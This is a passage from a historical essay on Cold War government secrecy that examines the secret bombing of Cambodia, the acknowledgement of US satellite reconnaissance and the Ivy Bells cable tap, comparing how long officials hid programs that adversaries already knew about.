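Compartmentation normally leaves people with part of the truth, but dual reporting gave them a complete, false account that an honest officer could find in the files and pass on to Congress in good faith.

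### Five legislators and a newspaper story

According to its own later account, the administration had privately told five members of Congress about the bombing by the summer of 1969: Senators Richard Russell and John Stennis and Representatives Mendel Rivers, Gerald Ford and Leslie Arends. Russell had also been one of the four legislators who knew about the U-2. Stennis and Rivers chaired the two Armed Services Committees, but the administration did not inform the committees.

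Even this short list is uncertain. In July 1974 Representative Elizabeth Holtzman said that Arends could not remember any such briefing, though she allowed that he might have had one. The Defense Department had testified that he had been briefed. Rivers had died by then. The WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings. House Judiciary Committee, July 30, 1974* records the exchange. Another of the library's clips shows Representative Don Edwards complaining in the same debate that the members who heard about the bombing had been "very carefully selected".

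On 9 May 1969, 52 days after the bombing began, the *New York Times* Pentagon correspondent William Beecher reported that B-52s had raided enemy supply dumps and base camps in Cambodia "in recent weeks". He cited sources in the administration and noted that Cambodia had not protested. Anyone who read and believed the story knew about the bombing and its purpose, but Beecher did not report the false records or that the campaign would go on for another year.

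Eisenberg (2026) writes in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* that the story went nowhere, partly because the administration did not confirm it. Reporters and legislators would normally have expected the bombed country to complain, which would have given them a second source, but Hanoi said nothing and Cambodia seemed unconcerned. The story also made the bombing sound like a short border operation in a war full of air raids. A sceptical legislator who asked for the flight records would have found only targets in South Vietnam.

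The senior men on the military committees were the members of Congress best placed to demand an answer, and the administration was privately telling several of them about the bombing. As far as is known, none of them objected or told colleagues. Beecher's reporting had given readers reason to ask about the bombing, but they needed someone with the power to demand an answer.

Nixon and Kissinger took the story more seriously than Congress did. At their request, the FBI tapped the telephones of 13 officials and four journalists without warrants, but it never caught the leaker.

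On 30 April 1970 Nixon announced on television that American troops were going into Cambodia. He said that for five years neither the United States nor South Vietnam had "moved against these enemy sanctuaries", out of respect for Cambodia's neutrality. In fact, the Air Force had been bombing the sanctuaries for more than 13 months. The invasion set off huge protests, and in December Congress barred American ground troops from Cambodia and Laos. The ban did not cover bombing, and hardly anyone who voted on it knew how much there had already been.

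### Did Sihanouk agree to it?

Defenders of the secrecy said it protected Sihanouk. They argued that he was content to let the Americans attack the bases as long as he didn't have to acknowledge it. If Washington had announced the raids, they said, he would have had to protest, and perhaps to side openly with Hanoi.

There is some evidence that Sihanouk tacitly accepted the bombing. In January 1968 he told an American envoy, Chester Bowles, that he did not want any Vietnamese in Cambodia and would not oppose "hot pursuit" in uninhabited areas. He said "I would shut my eyes" where there were no Cambodians. In 1969 he was also moving towards restoring normal relations with the United States, and his government did not protest against the first B-52 raids.

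But Sihanouk had been talking about chasing retreating soldiers across the border. He had not agreed to 14 months of planned bombing, and the Defense Department's own estimates show that Cambodians lived in every area it bombed. The historian Kenton Clymer points out that nobody asked Sihanouk to approve the B-52 raids. Clymer also found that Sihanouk's government protested at the United Nations more than 100 times during Menu about American violations of Cambodian territory and airspace, although only one protest, in November 1969, mentioned B-52s. Kissinger was therefore wrong when he later claimed that Cambodia "never once protested."

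When the bombing became public in 1973, Sihanouk denied having requested or authorised it, according to *This Day In History*. His denial is weak evidence by itself. By then he was in exile and allied with Cambodian communists fighting an American-backed government, so he could hardly have admitted to inviting American bombers.

Sihanouk probably preferred attacks on the bases to having the Vietnamese there indefinitely, and he may have chosen to ignore some of the raids. This fell far short of consent, but it gave Washington a plausible reason not to announce the bombing publicly in 1969.

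Two later events weaken even this argument. Beecher's story put the raids on record in a major newspaper, and Sihanouk neither broke with Washington nor demanded an explanation. This is only a partial test, because he could ignore a newspaper more easily than a statement from the White House. Then on 18 March 1970, exactly a year after the first raid, General Lon Nol overthrew him. The new government wanted the North Vietnamese out and welcomed American troops, so secrecy no longer protected anyone in Phnom Penh from embarrassment. The Air Force still kept Menu secret through its end on 26 May, and the false records stayed in the files for another three years.

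The falsification also spread to reports of fighter-bomber strikes. According to a State Department telegram from the time, Captain George Moses, a former Air Force intelligence officer, testified in 1973 that he had falsified such reports for strikes in Cambodia between May 1970 and April 1971. Some of the aircraft had struck 100 miles inside the country. Concern for Sihanouk cannot explain these false reports, since he was already living in exile when they began.

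Kissinger also defended the secrecy by saying he had never meant it to last. He said that the administration had planned to acknowledge the first strike as soon as Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted, which it "firmly anticipated", and that neither did. His telephone calls make this hard to believe. He had told Laird before the first raid that Nixon could never acknowledge it. On the evening of 18 March he told General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that if the North Vietnamese retaliated "without any diplomatic screaming, we are in the driver's seat." He may well have had a statement ready in case of a protest, but he hoped not to need it.

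Domestic politics explains the secrecy better. Nixon wrote that Rogers and Laird feared "the fury of Congress and the media" if he widened the war. General Bruce Palmer, who had commanded troops in Vietnam and thought the bombing legitimate, wrote that the reporting system "had nothing to do with keeping the operations secret from the enemy".

### Why Hanoi kept quiet

Like Khrushchev with the U-2, North Vietnam had its own reason to keep the American bombing secret. It denied having any troops in Cambodia, and could not easily complain that the Americans were bombing its bases there without admitting that the bases existed. According to Kissinger, its negotiators never raised the subject in either the formal or the secret peace talks.

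The North Vietnamese could count the raids and see what the bombs had hit, while the Americans had trouble learning what they had hit. Wheeler judged the first raid a success because crews had seen large secondary explosions. The Army sent a 13-man patrol to inspect the site the same day, but it met heavy fire and only two of the men got out. For that raid at least, Hanoi probably knew better than the Pentagon how much damage the bombers had done. But it could not see from the ground who in Washington knew about the bombing, or that the Air Force was recording the raids as strikes somewhere else.

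### How Congress found out

Knight complained to his commander about the false reports. He then received two poor ratings, missed a promotion and resigned from the Air Force. In December 1972 he wrote about the bombing to Senator William Proxmire, a critic of the Pentagon, who passed the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Armed Services Committee. Hughes did not use it straight away.

In March 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The department's reply listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970. The administration said it had briefed the committee's chairman, John Stennis, on the earlier attacks. If so, he could have told his colleagues that the reply was wrong, but he was still recovering after a robber shot him in January.

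On 12 July General George Brown appeared before the committee, which was considering his nomination as Air Force chief of staff. He had commanded the air force in Vietnam in 1969. Hughes asked him whether the United States had bombed Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked the committee to close the session, then confirmed the bombing. On 16 July the new Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, publicly acknowledged the raids. A bibliography at Clemson University dates the hearings on the bombing from 16 July to 9 August.

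| Group | When it learned of the bombing | Lag behind Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the *New York Times*, without confirmation | 9 May 1969 | 52 days |
| The five selected legislators | By the summer of 1969 | A few months at most |
| Proxmire, from Knight's letter | December 1972 | About 45 months |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | 12 July 1973 | Almost 52 months |
| The public, by official acknowledgement | 16 July 1973 | Almost 52 months |

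Knight told the senators that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. The Pentagon confirmed that officials above him had authorised the procedures he described, but it was harder to establish which ones. Laird said he had approved a separate reporting procedure but no falsification. Kissinger called the falsification "deplorable" and said the White House had neither ordered nor known about it.

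About three weeks after Laird's denial, the committee released a top-secret memorandum of 20 November 1969. According to Time's *The World*, it showed that Laird had approved false reporting to hide the raids. Kissinger had discussed the plan with the Joint Staff officer who helped design it, so he probably knew the reports would be false in some way, even if he did not know that Knight was burning papers.

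Wheeler argued that nobody had intended to deceive, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. This may have been a defence under military law, but it did not apply to the committee, which was outside the chain of command and had received a false answer in March.

American aircraft continued to bomb Cambodia openly after Menu, but Congress had already moved to end the bombing by the time of the hearings. On 30 June Nixon, facing a cutoff of funds, agreed to stop by 15 August unless Congress approved more bombing. This was almost two weeks before Hughes questioned Brown, so the disclosure of Menu cannot have caused his agreement.

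The disclosure had more influence on the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in November 1973. It requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them within 60 to 90 days unless Congress authorises the operation. Members had been working on such a law for years, and the hearings gave them a new example of why they wanted one. The resolution would not necessarily have exposed Menu, since a President who let the Air Force falsify its records could also have ignored a reporting deadline, but he would have been breaking a specific law by doing so.

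### The impeachment article

In the summer of 1974 the House Judiciary Committee considered impeaching Nixon, mainly over the Watergate break-in at the Democratic Party's offices and his attempts to cover it up. On 30 July Representative John Conyers proposed an article of impeachment that charged Nixon with giving Congress "false and misleading statements concerning the existence, scope, and nature" of the bombing of Cambodia.

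Hardly anyone disputed the facts. The committee's staff had compiled a 599-page volume of evidence on them, according to a list at Western Piedmont Community College. Peter Rodino, the chairman, wanted articles that Republicans could support and pressed Conyers to withdraw this one. Delbert Latta, a Republican, argued that governments at war do things they cannot put in the newspapers. WPA Film Library footage shows Lawrence Hogan, another Republican, denying that the bombs had fallen on Cambodian citizens, though the Pentagon's own population estimates made his claim very unlikely.

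John Seiberling, a Democrat from Ohio, agreed that Nixon had misled Congress about an act of war. His district included Kent State University, where National Guardsmen had killed four students during the protests of May 1970. He still opposed the impeachment article, because Congress had let other presidents do similar things without punishment. Robert Drinan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected to choosing articles by whether they would pass. He thought that a secret war, fought without the knowledge or consent of Congress, was what the framers of the Constitution had feared most.

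Eisenberg records that all the Republicans and nine Democrats voted against the article. The House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) lists 17 Republicans and 21 Democrats as members, which makes the vote 26 to 12. The committee recommended three other articles, and Nixon resigned on 9 August before the full House could vote on them. Gerald Ford, one of the five legislators on the administration's list, succeeded him.

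The private briefings of 1969 made the impeachment article harder to pass. During the debate Caldwell Butler, a Republican, pressed Holtzman to list the members who had been briefed. Each name strengthened the argument that Congress shared the blame, even though those members had never told their committees and Congress had never had a chance to vote on the bombing.

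## Reconnaissance satellites and the Ivy Bells cable tap

When the Nixon administration admitted the bombing of Cambodia in July 1973, most Americans learned something new. They would have learned much less from an admission that the United States photographed the Soviet Union from space. By then, Moscow had known about the satellite photography for at least nine years, and so had many Americans who followed the subject, but the U.S. government did not publicly confirm it until 1978. In 1985 and 1986, officials also tried to stop the Washington Post from describing Ivy Bells, a tap on a Soviet undersea cable, although the Soviet Union had already found and removed the device.

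In both cases, officials knew that the adversary had discovered the program, so they had to argue that secrecy was still useful. They could not say they had honestly believed the adversary was unaware, which excuses part of the secrecy around the atomic bomb.

### A public program becomes secret

In August 1960, three and a half months after the Soviets shot down a U-2, the CIA recovered its first useful film from a satellite. That one-day mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson 2007), a collection of declassified records. The CIA disguised the program, CORONA, as a series of scientific satellites.

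The Air Force was developing its own photographic satellite, SAMOS, much more openly. Anyone could learn of the plans from public hearings in Congress (Richelson, *Lifting the Veil*). President Eisenhower wanted to keep secret only the satellite's photographs, the details of its operations and the work on sharper cameras. As late as April 1961, the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory listed "Satellite Reconnaissance" (Richelson 2008, *Out of the Black*).

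President Kennedy ended this openness during his first year in office. He feared that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to attack satellites that the United States admitted using against them. Some of his advisers objected that a hidden program would be easier to portray as illicit. In September 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to coordinate the CIA and Air Force satellites, and classified the office's existence. The following March, the Defense Department extended secrecy to all military space programs, because hiding only the sensitive ones would have revealed which ones they were.

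The Soviets could watch the satellites pass overhead and read about them in American magazines. In January 1964 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote in *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* that the Soviets were "certainly aware" of the program, though probably unsure of its scope and quality. The previous summer Khrushchev had told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that the Soviet Union was also photographing the United States from space, and had offered to show him pictures.

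The public therefore learned of the program's existence and purpose at the same time as Moscow or shortly after. But the government did not officially acknowledge the program until more than 14 years after Moscow learned of it, even counting from Johnson's memorandum.

### The case for silence

In May 1966 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, submitted a proposal to disclose the satellites. Five senior officials reviewed it in the State Department's *Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance* (1966) and advised against it on political grounds alone, leaving technical security aside.

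The five officials argued that Soviet leaders were willing to tolerate secret photography by both sides but could not accept a public announcement of it. An announcement would force those leaders to admit to their own people and army that the Americans could see past Soviet secrecy and that the leadership had known it, because claiming ignorance would make them look vulnerable. China, by then a bitter rival, would accuse them of colluding with Washington. The officials expected a loud Soviet protest and did not completely rule out an attack on a satellite. They also feared that large-scale camouflage, begun for the sake of morale, might accidentally hide things that the Soviets had not realised the satellites could see.

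This was tacit collusion, in which two rivals keep the same secret without an agreement because disclosure would harm both. Disclosure could have deprived Washington of its satellite photographs and would have embarrassed Moscow. Eisenhower's analysts had expected something like this. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that the Soviet response would depend even more on publicity than on how well the satellites worked.

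Richard Leghorn, whose company built CORONA's camera, had argued in 1959 that secrecy put the satellites in the "worst possible" light by making them look like espionage. He wanted a political campaign to win acceptance for them. An open program might have seemed normal sooner, but in 1961 the United States had just lost its flights over the Soviet Union and had no good substitute for the satellites, so Kennedy had reason not to try it.

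The danger shrank as the Soviets came to rely on satellites themselves. According to a memorandum described by the Federation of American Scientists, CIA director John McCone said in July 1963 that the United States had established that the Soviets were taking photographs from orbit. That autumn, the Soviets agreed to general principles of space law at the United Nations without insisting on a ban on reconnaissance. They still called American satellites spies, but they had less reason to start a fight in which they could lose their own.

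### "National technical means"

In May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements limiting their countries' strategic weapons. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification", and neither would interfere with those means or deliberately conceal its weapons from them. The phrase mainly meant satellites. Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* explains that, in practice, each government had promised not to destroy or obstruct the other's satellites. But American officials still could not publicly acknowledge that the United States had any.

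Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird wanted to change this, as he had wanted the bombing of Cambodia to be public. On 8 June he told Kissinger that the satellites were "widely known" and that acknowledging them would help convince people that the United States could catch cheating. Five of his senior officials disagreed, including John McLucas, who was also the director of the NRO.

Tucker, McLucas and colleagues gave the fullest defence of the silence in *Revelation of "Fact Of" Satellite Reconnaissance*. They argued that an admission would not win votes, because everyone concerned with ratification already knew or assumed that the satellites existed. Official confirmation, however, could put Soviet leaders in "an untenable position", because their own military and security services would press them to respond. It could also provoke other countries to have satellite photography declared illegal.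 Such a ruling could undermine the agreements, which required verification to respect international law.

They also worried that officials would not be able to stop at admitting what they called the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance. Reporters and legislators would then ask what the cameras could see, and Moscow would learn from the answers what the cameras missed and therefore where it could cheat.

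Kissinger decided against disclosure within days of Laird's letter. The argument about Soviet embarrassment was weaker by then than in 1966, because Brezhnev had just signed a promise not to interfere with the satellites. But the argument about details had become stronger, because the Soviets now had a treaty they might want to evade.

### What nobody could say

Congress was better informed about the satellites than it had been about the U-2 or Cambodia. According to Tucker and his colleagues, existing policy was to secretly brief those responsible for ratifying the agreements on all the relevant capabilities. But the secrecy limited public debate. Senators who supported the agreements could not tell voters that satellites were counting Soviet missile silos, and opponents could not use their briefings to explain what the satellites missed.

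Tucker and his colleagues proposed that officials who were asked directly should say that the United States had several means of verification and did not discuss them "even in broad qualitative terms". The public would have had to trust a treaty with a hostile power on the word of people who would not say how they would enforce it. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, pointed out in 1974 that officials questioned in public had to either break the security rules or seem evasive.

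American officials were evasive even with allies. In February 1971 Manlio Brosio, NATO's Secretary General, raised a French press report that the Soviets might destroy an American "spy satellite". General Royal Allison, a member of the American arms control delegation, replied that he had no information about this. *Discussion of "Spy Satellite" Programs* (1971), a National Reconnaissance Office memorandum to the CIA's director, approved of his answer.

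Secrecy about the satellites could leave people too trusting of them as well as too sceptical. The Space Review finds signs that by the early 1970s Americans were overestimating what satellites could verify. This worried the people who built and operated them, who were best placed to correct the mistake but could not do so publicly.

The secrecy also hindered the reconnaissance work. In January 1962 a Defense Department representative complained that officials had withheld information about a new CORONA camera from organisations that would have to interpret its pictures, including the Air Force's bomber command. He thought national security had "already suffered materially" as a result.

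### Carter's acknowledgement

By 1978 President Carter was negotiating a second SALT treaty and faced the same doubts about verification. Cyrus Vance, his Secretary of State, was one of the strongest supporters of an official acknowledgement. Vance had been one of the five officials who advised against disclosure in 1966, though they had allowed that a disarmament agreement might one day require it.

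Carter approved the change on 21 September and announced it in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October. American diplomats had told Soviet diplomats about it a few days before the speech, so Moscow received official notice of the satellites before the American public did.

The reaction was mild, according to the CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). Members of Congress thought the announcement "a bit of a non-event". A Soviet diplomat called photographic satellites the "backbone" of both sides' verification, though he warned that other countries might be sensitive about them. The admission provoked no Soviet crisis, though Kissinger had refused to risk it six years earlier. It still might not have been safe in 1966, when there was no treaty and Soviet leaders had less experience with satellites of their own.

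Carter's admission that the satellites existed ended an awkward official silence but gave voters little they could use to judge the treaty. The opponents of disclosure were right that it would not settle the argument about verification. Members of the public still doubted that the United States could catch cheating. State Department officials concluded that they might have to say more, and other officials were already studying whether to release some photographs.

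The rapid loss of secrecy that Tucker and his colleagues feared did not happen. According to Richelson's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007), the government waited until 1987 to admit that its satellites could deliver pictures almost immediately, and until 1996 to admit that they also intercepted signals. Three days before Carter's speech, the National Reconnaissance Office reminded staff in *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that their organisation was "still not officially admissible".

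By then newspapers had already published the NRO's name. The *New York Times* mentioned it in 1971, and the *Washington Post* published a long article in December 1973 after a congressional report disclosed the office by accident. For several years the Pentagon's press office would confirm that the NRO existed if a reporter asked. In 1980 an outside consultant mentioned this practice in a paper that argued for declassifying the name. Someone, apparently the NRO's deputy director, circled the sentence, and the press office later stopped confirming the NRO's existence.

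Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, had concluded that the NRO's existence should not be classified. When he wrote about it in 1991, he still had to call it the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency". The government acknowledged the NRO on 18 September 1992, almost 19 years after Soviet officials could have read its name in the Washington Post. The acknowledgment followed pressure from the Senate intelligence committee and a recommendation from an official review panel.

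### The tap and the man who sold it

According to later accounts, Ivy Bells began in the early 1970s in the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Pacific coast. Navy divers working from a submarine placed a recording device around a military communications cable on the seabed. The device picked up the signals without cutting into the cable, and divers returned from time to time to collect the tapes.

The National Security Agency (NSA) translated and studied the recordings. Ronald Pelton, a Russian speaker who earned $24,500 a year there, resigned in July 1979 after going bankrupt. He telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington on 14 January 1980 and visited it the next day. The FBI later said he had told Soviet officials about a place where the United States was getting information from their country. According to an affidavit quoted in *Eavesdropping System Betrayed* (Woodward and Tyler, 1986),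 he chose to disclose this project because the Soviets could understand it "without much technical discussion".

Pelton shaved off his beard inside the embassy, dressed like the embassy's workers, and left on their shuttle bus to avoid the FBI agents watching the building. Soviet officers questioned him in Vienna in October 1980 and again in January 1983, each time for several days at about eight hours a day. They paid him $35,000 in all. He returned to Vienna in April 1985 but missed his Soviet contacts.

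American officials later found physical evidence that the Soviets had discovered the operation, and became convinced that they had the device. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had spoken to Pelton by telephone in 1980, defected in August 1985. Without his defection, the Americans might never have learned how the Soviets had discovered the operation. FBI agents used Yurchenko's information to identify Pelton and arrested him that November.

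NBC named Ivy Bells on 27 November 1985 and said it appeared to be a Navy eavesdropping operation, according to the Washington Post's *Earlier Spy Reports Went Unprosecuted* (1986). That was 70 months after Pelton's visit to the embassy. Whether the Soviets knew the secret before the American public did depends on how one describes it, however. Newspapers had reported in the mid-1970s that American submarines eavesdropped on the Soviets, so the general practice was public before Pelton sold information about this particular operation.

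Neither Woodward and Tyler nor their editor, Benjamin Bradlee, recorded what congressional committees knew about the tap. The House and Senate had permanent intelligence committees by the time Pelton betrayed it, but without a briefing date, it is impossible to calculate how long after the Soviets the committees learned of it.

### The dispute with the Washington Post

Bob Woodward had learned in detail how the tap worked by September 1985, before anyone at the Post had heard of Pelton. Bradlee, the paper's executive editor, had no thought of publishing it until Pelton's arrest changed his mind. In *The Post and Pelton* (1986), Bradlee described asking General William Odom, the NSA's director, on 5 December why Americans should not know what the Russians knew.

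Odom answered that the information was still extremely sensitive and that the government did not know exactly what the Russians had. He also hoped Pelton would plead guilty and spare the government a public trial. *Bradlee Tells Secrets Story, but Can't Allay the Doubts* later argued more precisely that only Pelton and the Soviets knew everything he had sold, so Woodward might have picked up details that Pelton had never known or had kept to himself. Bradlee took this concern seriously. His editors were not completely convinced that the Soviets knew every detail, and they repeatedly delayed the story.

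According to *Questions of National Security*, officials also argued that a press report could confirm important details even if Moscow already had them, and that other countries the United States might spy on did not necessarily know the technique. The second argument was harder for the Post to answer because it did not depend on what Pelton had told the Soviets.

Richard Helms, a former CIA director, thought in February 1986 that the Russians almost certainly knew the whole story, but that Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for less than a year, might not. If the Post published, Helms thought, Gorbachev would find out, and his reaction could be volatile. Helms did not tell the editors what to do. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also doubted that the story contained anything new to the Russians, but on balance advised against printing it.

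In May Odom and William Casey, the CIA's director, turned to threats, raising the possibility of prosecution under a 1950 law against disclosing classified communications intelligence. The Post's lawyers thought that the story might technically break the law, but that the government's case was weaker because the Soviets already knew what was in it. On 10 May President Reagan telephoned Katharine Graham, the chairman of the Post's parent company, to ask her not to publish.

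On 19 May NBC again reported the operation. Within hours, Casey asked the Justice Department to consider charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington Post Spy Story Altered After Reagan Call*. Experts quoted in the Washington Times' *Experts say Soviets learned 'nothing new' from NBC show* (1986) said the Kremlin had gained nothing from the broadcast. On 21 May the Post published its story without a description of the device.

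Prosecutors then revealed a good deal themselves at Pelton's trial, where one of his former superiors described the NSA's work on messages from the highest Soviet authorities. *Super-Secret Work Revealed* describes these disclosures as surprising after the effort to silence the Post. According to The Harvard Crimson's *K School Opens Center to Study Press*, Bradlee said later that year that some of the testimony had been new to his own paper.

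Divisions within the government help explain this apparent hypocrisy. Intelligence officials had fought the FBI and the Justice Department over whether to prosecute at all, because they feared what a trial would reveal. They lost because the administration wanted to crack down on spying. Its decision shows that it thought a conviction justified some disclosure, but it rejected the Post's judgement that informing the public did as well.

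### Useful and empty silence

After an adversary discovers a secret program, official silence about it is still useful if breaking that silence would give someone harmful information they lack, or force the adversary to act on something it prefers to ignore. The silence serves no purpose if only people at home would learn anything from an official disclosure. The same program can involve both kinds of silence.

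Refusing to admit that American satellites photographed the Soviet Union was useful in the early 1960s, when an admission might have pushed Moscow into attacking the satellites. The refusal served little purpose after the 1972 agreements protected them, but secrecy about what the cameras could see still had value. In 1978 the government charged William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, with selling Moscow the manual for the newest American photographic satellite. The Soviets paid $3,000 for it, even though they had known about such satellites for well over a decade. By contrast, it is hard to see what anyone gained by hiding the NRO's name after 1973.

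Helms's worry about Gorbachev resembles the argument for silence about satellites, but it is weaker. In the 1960s silence helped the United States keep taking photographs that Moscow could have tried to stop. The Soviets had already removed the tap, so there was no operation at that spot left to protect. Gorbachev might still have reacted angrily. The risk would have been greater if the Navy was using similar devices elsewhere, but officials could hardly have told a newspaper that it was.

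The Post's final version included most of what the public had reason to know and left out what another target might use. Readers learned that a low-paid analyst had sold the secret of an expensive operation for $35,000, and that hundreds or thousands of others in similar jobs could do the same. They didn't need to know how the device worked to ask whether the NSA supervised such people properly.

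## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The table below compares the six American programs. The lag is how long after the adversary the public learned of each program. Where official acknowledgement came later, a second figure gives the wait for it.

| Program | How the adversary learned, and how much | Legislators | Officials left out | The public | Lag | How the secret ended |
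|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Spies, from September 1941 or by February 1943; by 1945 a good deal about how it worked | Seven leaders in 1944 | Truman, until April 1945 | August 1945 | 30 to 47 months | The United States used the bomb |
| Venona | Spies, by about 1947; some translations from 1949 | At least one, date unknown | CIA, until 1952; Truman, perhaps always | Partly in 1986, officially in 1995 | About 39 years; 48 to acknowledgement | A federal commission pressed for the files |
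| U-2 | Radar, July 1956; existence and purpose, but not the type of plane | Four, the first two in February 1956; a House committee after May 1960 | Many CIA analysts, dates unknown | A Soviet accusation in July 1956, an admission in May 1960 | Days to the accusation; 46 months to the admission | The Soviets shot down a plane and caught its pilot |
| Cambodia | As the target, March 1969; existence, purpose and damage | Five by summer 1969; a Senate committee in July 1973 | The Secretary of the Air Force, date unknown | A news story in May 1969, an admission in July 1973 | 52 days; almost 52 months to the admission | A former officer's letter led to a Senate hearing |
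| Satellites | Published plans and tracking, by 1964 at the latest; existence and purpose | Public hearings at first, secret briefings by 1972 | Some interpreters of the pictures, dates unknown | At about the same time as Moscow | Little or none; over 14 years to acknowledgement | Carter wanted support for a treaty |
| Ivy Bells | A former employee, January 1980; later the device itself | Unknown | Unknown | November 1985 | 70 months | A defector's information led to an arrest, and the press reported the tap |

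In five of the six cases, the adversary had solid knowledge of the program before the public did. The satellites are the exception, because anyone could read about the plans in the record of public hearings.

At least one member of Congress knew about each program except Ivy Bells, for which the record does not show whether any did. Two senators heard about the U-2 more than four months before Moscow did. For the bomb, the U-2 and Cambodia, a few senior members knew but the full committees did not.

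Spies told Moscow how the bomb worked, while radar and air raids revealed little beyond a program's existence and purpose.

None of these secrets ended because the operators decided there was no point in hiding from the public what the adversary already knew. Carter came closest, but he acknowledged the satellites for the sake of a treaty, more than 14 years after American officials were sure that Moscow knew about them. A Senate committee forced the admission about Cambodia, but only with help from a man who had burned the records.

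The lags run from days to 48 years and don't all measure the same thing, so averaging them would make no sense. A longer lag is not necessarily more harmful. Most of Venona's 48 years came after the spy trials of the early 1950s, while the 52 months of official silence about Cambodia covered a campaign that Congress might have stopped.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

All six programs were American, but two episodes from other countries suggest that the pattern isn't peculiar to American government. Two episodes are too few to show how common it is.

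In January 1947 Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. They did not tell the full Cabinet, and they left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the ministers for finance and trade, who had objected a few months earlier to the cost of a plant for enriching uranium. Margaret Gowing's official history, published in 1974, is the standard account.

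Parliament learned of Britain's atomic weapons work in May 1948, when the Minister of Defence answered a question the government had arranged. He said Britain was developing all types of modern weapons, including atomic ones, and gave no details. The government hid the cost among ordinary items in its spending estimates. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was astonished to learn that his predecessors had spent about £100 million on atomic energy without Parliament noticing.

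Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, returned to Britain and from 1946 headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the government's atomic research station. He also helped the team designing the British bomb. From 1947 to 1949 he met with a Soviet intelligence officer in London. It is unclear when he first told Moscow about the decision to build a weapon, but he could have done so months before the minister's answer in 1948 and years before members of Parliament could have found out the cost.

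Attlee said later that he had not thought some of his Cabinet colleagues fit to be trusted with such secrets, but the leak came from a physicist whom the security service had cleared. Keeping the details from Parliament was at least partly a precaution against the Soviet Union. Attlee excluded Dalton and Cripps, however, because they had already shown that they might vote no.

The Soviet episode took place during the first round of the SALT talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. According to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*, the Americans accepted a Soviet proposal to ban all news announcements and briefings, and the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semyonov, told reporters that this was "a time to be silent with the press."

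The Soviet military also kept secrets from Soviet civilian negotiators, including Semyonov, a deputy foreign minister. According to John Newhouse's 1973 history of the SALT talks, *Cold Dawn*, Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer in the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside and told him that the Americans had no need to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians, because such things were the military's business. The American delegates knew more about Soviet missiles than some of the Soviet officials who were negotiating over them.

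This is an American anecdote about a private conversation, so it deserves some caution. But a Soviet participant in later arms talks described the same division in a transcript held by the National Security Archive. "No one attempted to educate the Foreign Ministry on military matters," he recalled, except as a favour between friends. In another excerpt at the Archive, a Soviet negotiator told his former opponents that the Americans had been much better educated in strategic doctrine. He had found it hard even to report to Moscow what they were talking about.

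Moynihan thought this kind of ignorance helped ruin the Soviet Union, because the people running it rarely knew what was going on. Ogarkov, who had no voters or newspapers to fear, was guarding the military's control over a subject, and officials can do that under any form of government.

### Secrecy aimed outside or inside

Gibbs (1995), a political scientist, compared three explanations of government secrecy that imply different answers about why officials would keep a secret an adversary already knows. The external-threat explanation is that officials hide information from foreign powers. The bureaucratic explanation is that they classify documents out of routine or to gain an advantage over other agencies. The internal-threat explanation is that they mainly hide information from their own public, either because they think the national interest requires it or to protect themselves.

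The external-threat explanation implies that officials won't bother to hide a program the enemy already knows about, but they will still hide it if their aim is to keep it from the public.

Gibbs tested the three explanations on American policy in the Congo, which became independent from Belgium in June 1960. American officials detested its first Prime Minister, Patrice Lumumba, and feared him more after he accepted Soviet military aid. The CIA backed Colonel Joseph Mobutu, who overthrew Lumumba in September, and it also plotted to poison Lumumba. Lumumba's Congolese enemies murdered him in January 1961. A Senate inquiry later found no evidence that the United States had taken part in the murder itself, though several historians disagree.

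The American representative at the United Nations publicly insisted that nobody should intervene unilaterally in the Congo, while *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, reported that "American imperialists" were giving Mobutu enormous sums of money. Much of the evidence on the American side came out only in 1975, under pressure from Congress. Gibbs concluded that protecting operational details from Moscow could explain some of the secrecy, but that hiding the whole intervention made sense only if the aim was to keep it from the public. He found little sign of rivalry between agencies, because the State Department generally knew what the CIA was doing.

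Gibbs's evidence of Soviet knowledge is weaker than he suggests. *Pravda* would probably have accused the Americans of paying Mobutu whether or not Soviet intelligence had any proof, so the accusation, though true, doesn't establish that Moscow knew. Gibbs also presents the three explanations as deliberately exaggerated types and calls his findings tentative. One case, however well documented, can't show which type is most common.

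The internal-threat explanation fits the bombing of Cambodia best, because Hanoi knew about it from the start. It also fits Eisenhower's worry that the U-2 flights would cost him the confidence of Americans. The atomic bomb is mostly a case of external threat. The bureaucratic explanation fits both Ogarkov and the Army's reluctance to share Venona with the CIA.

### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

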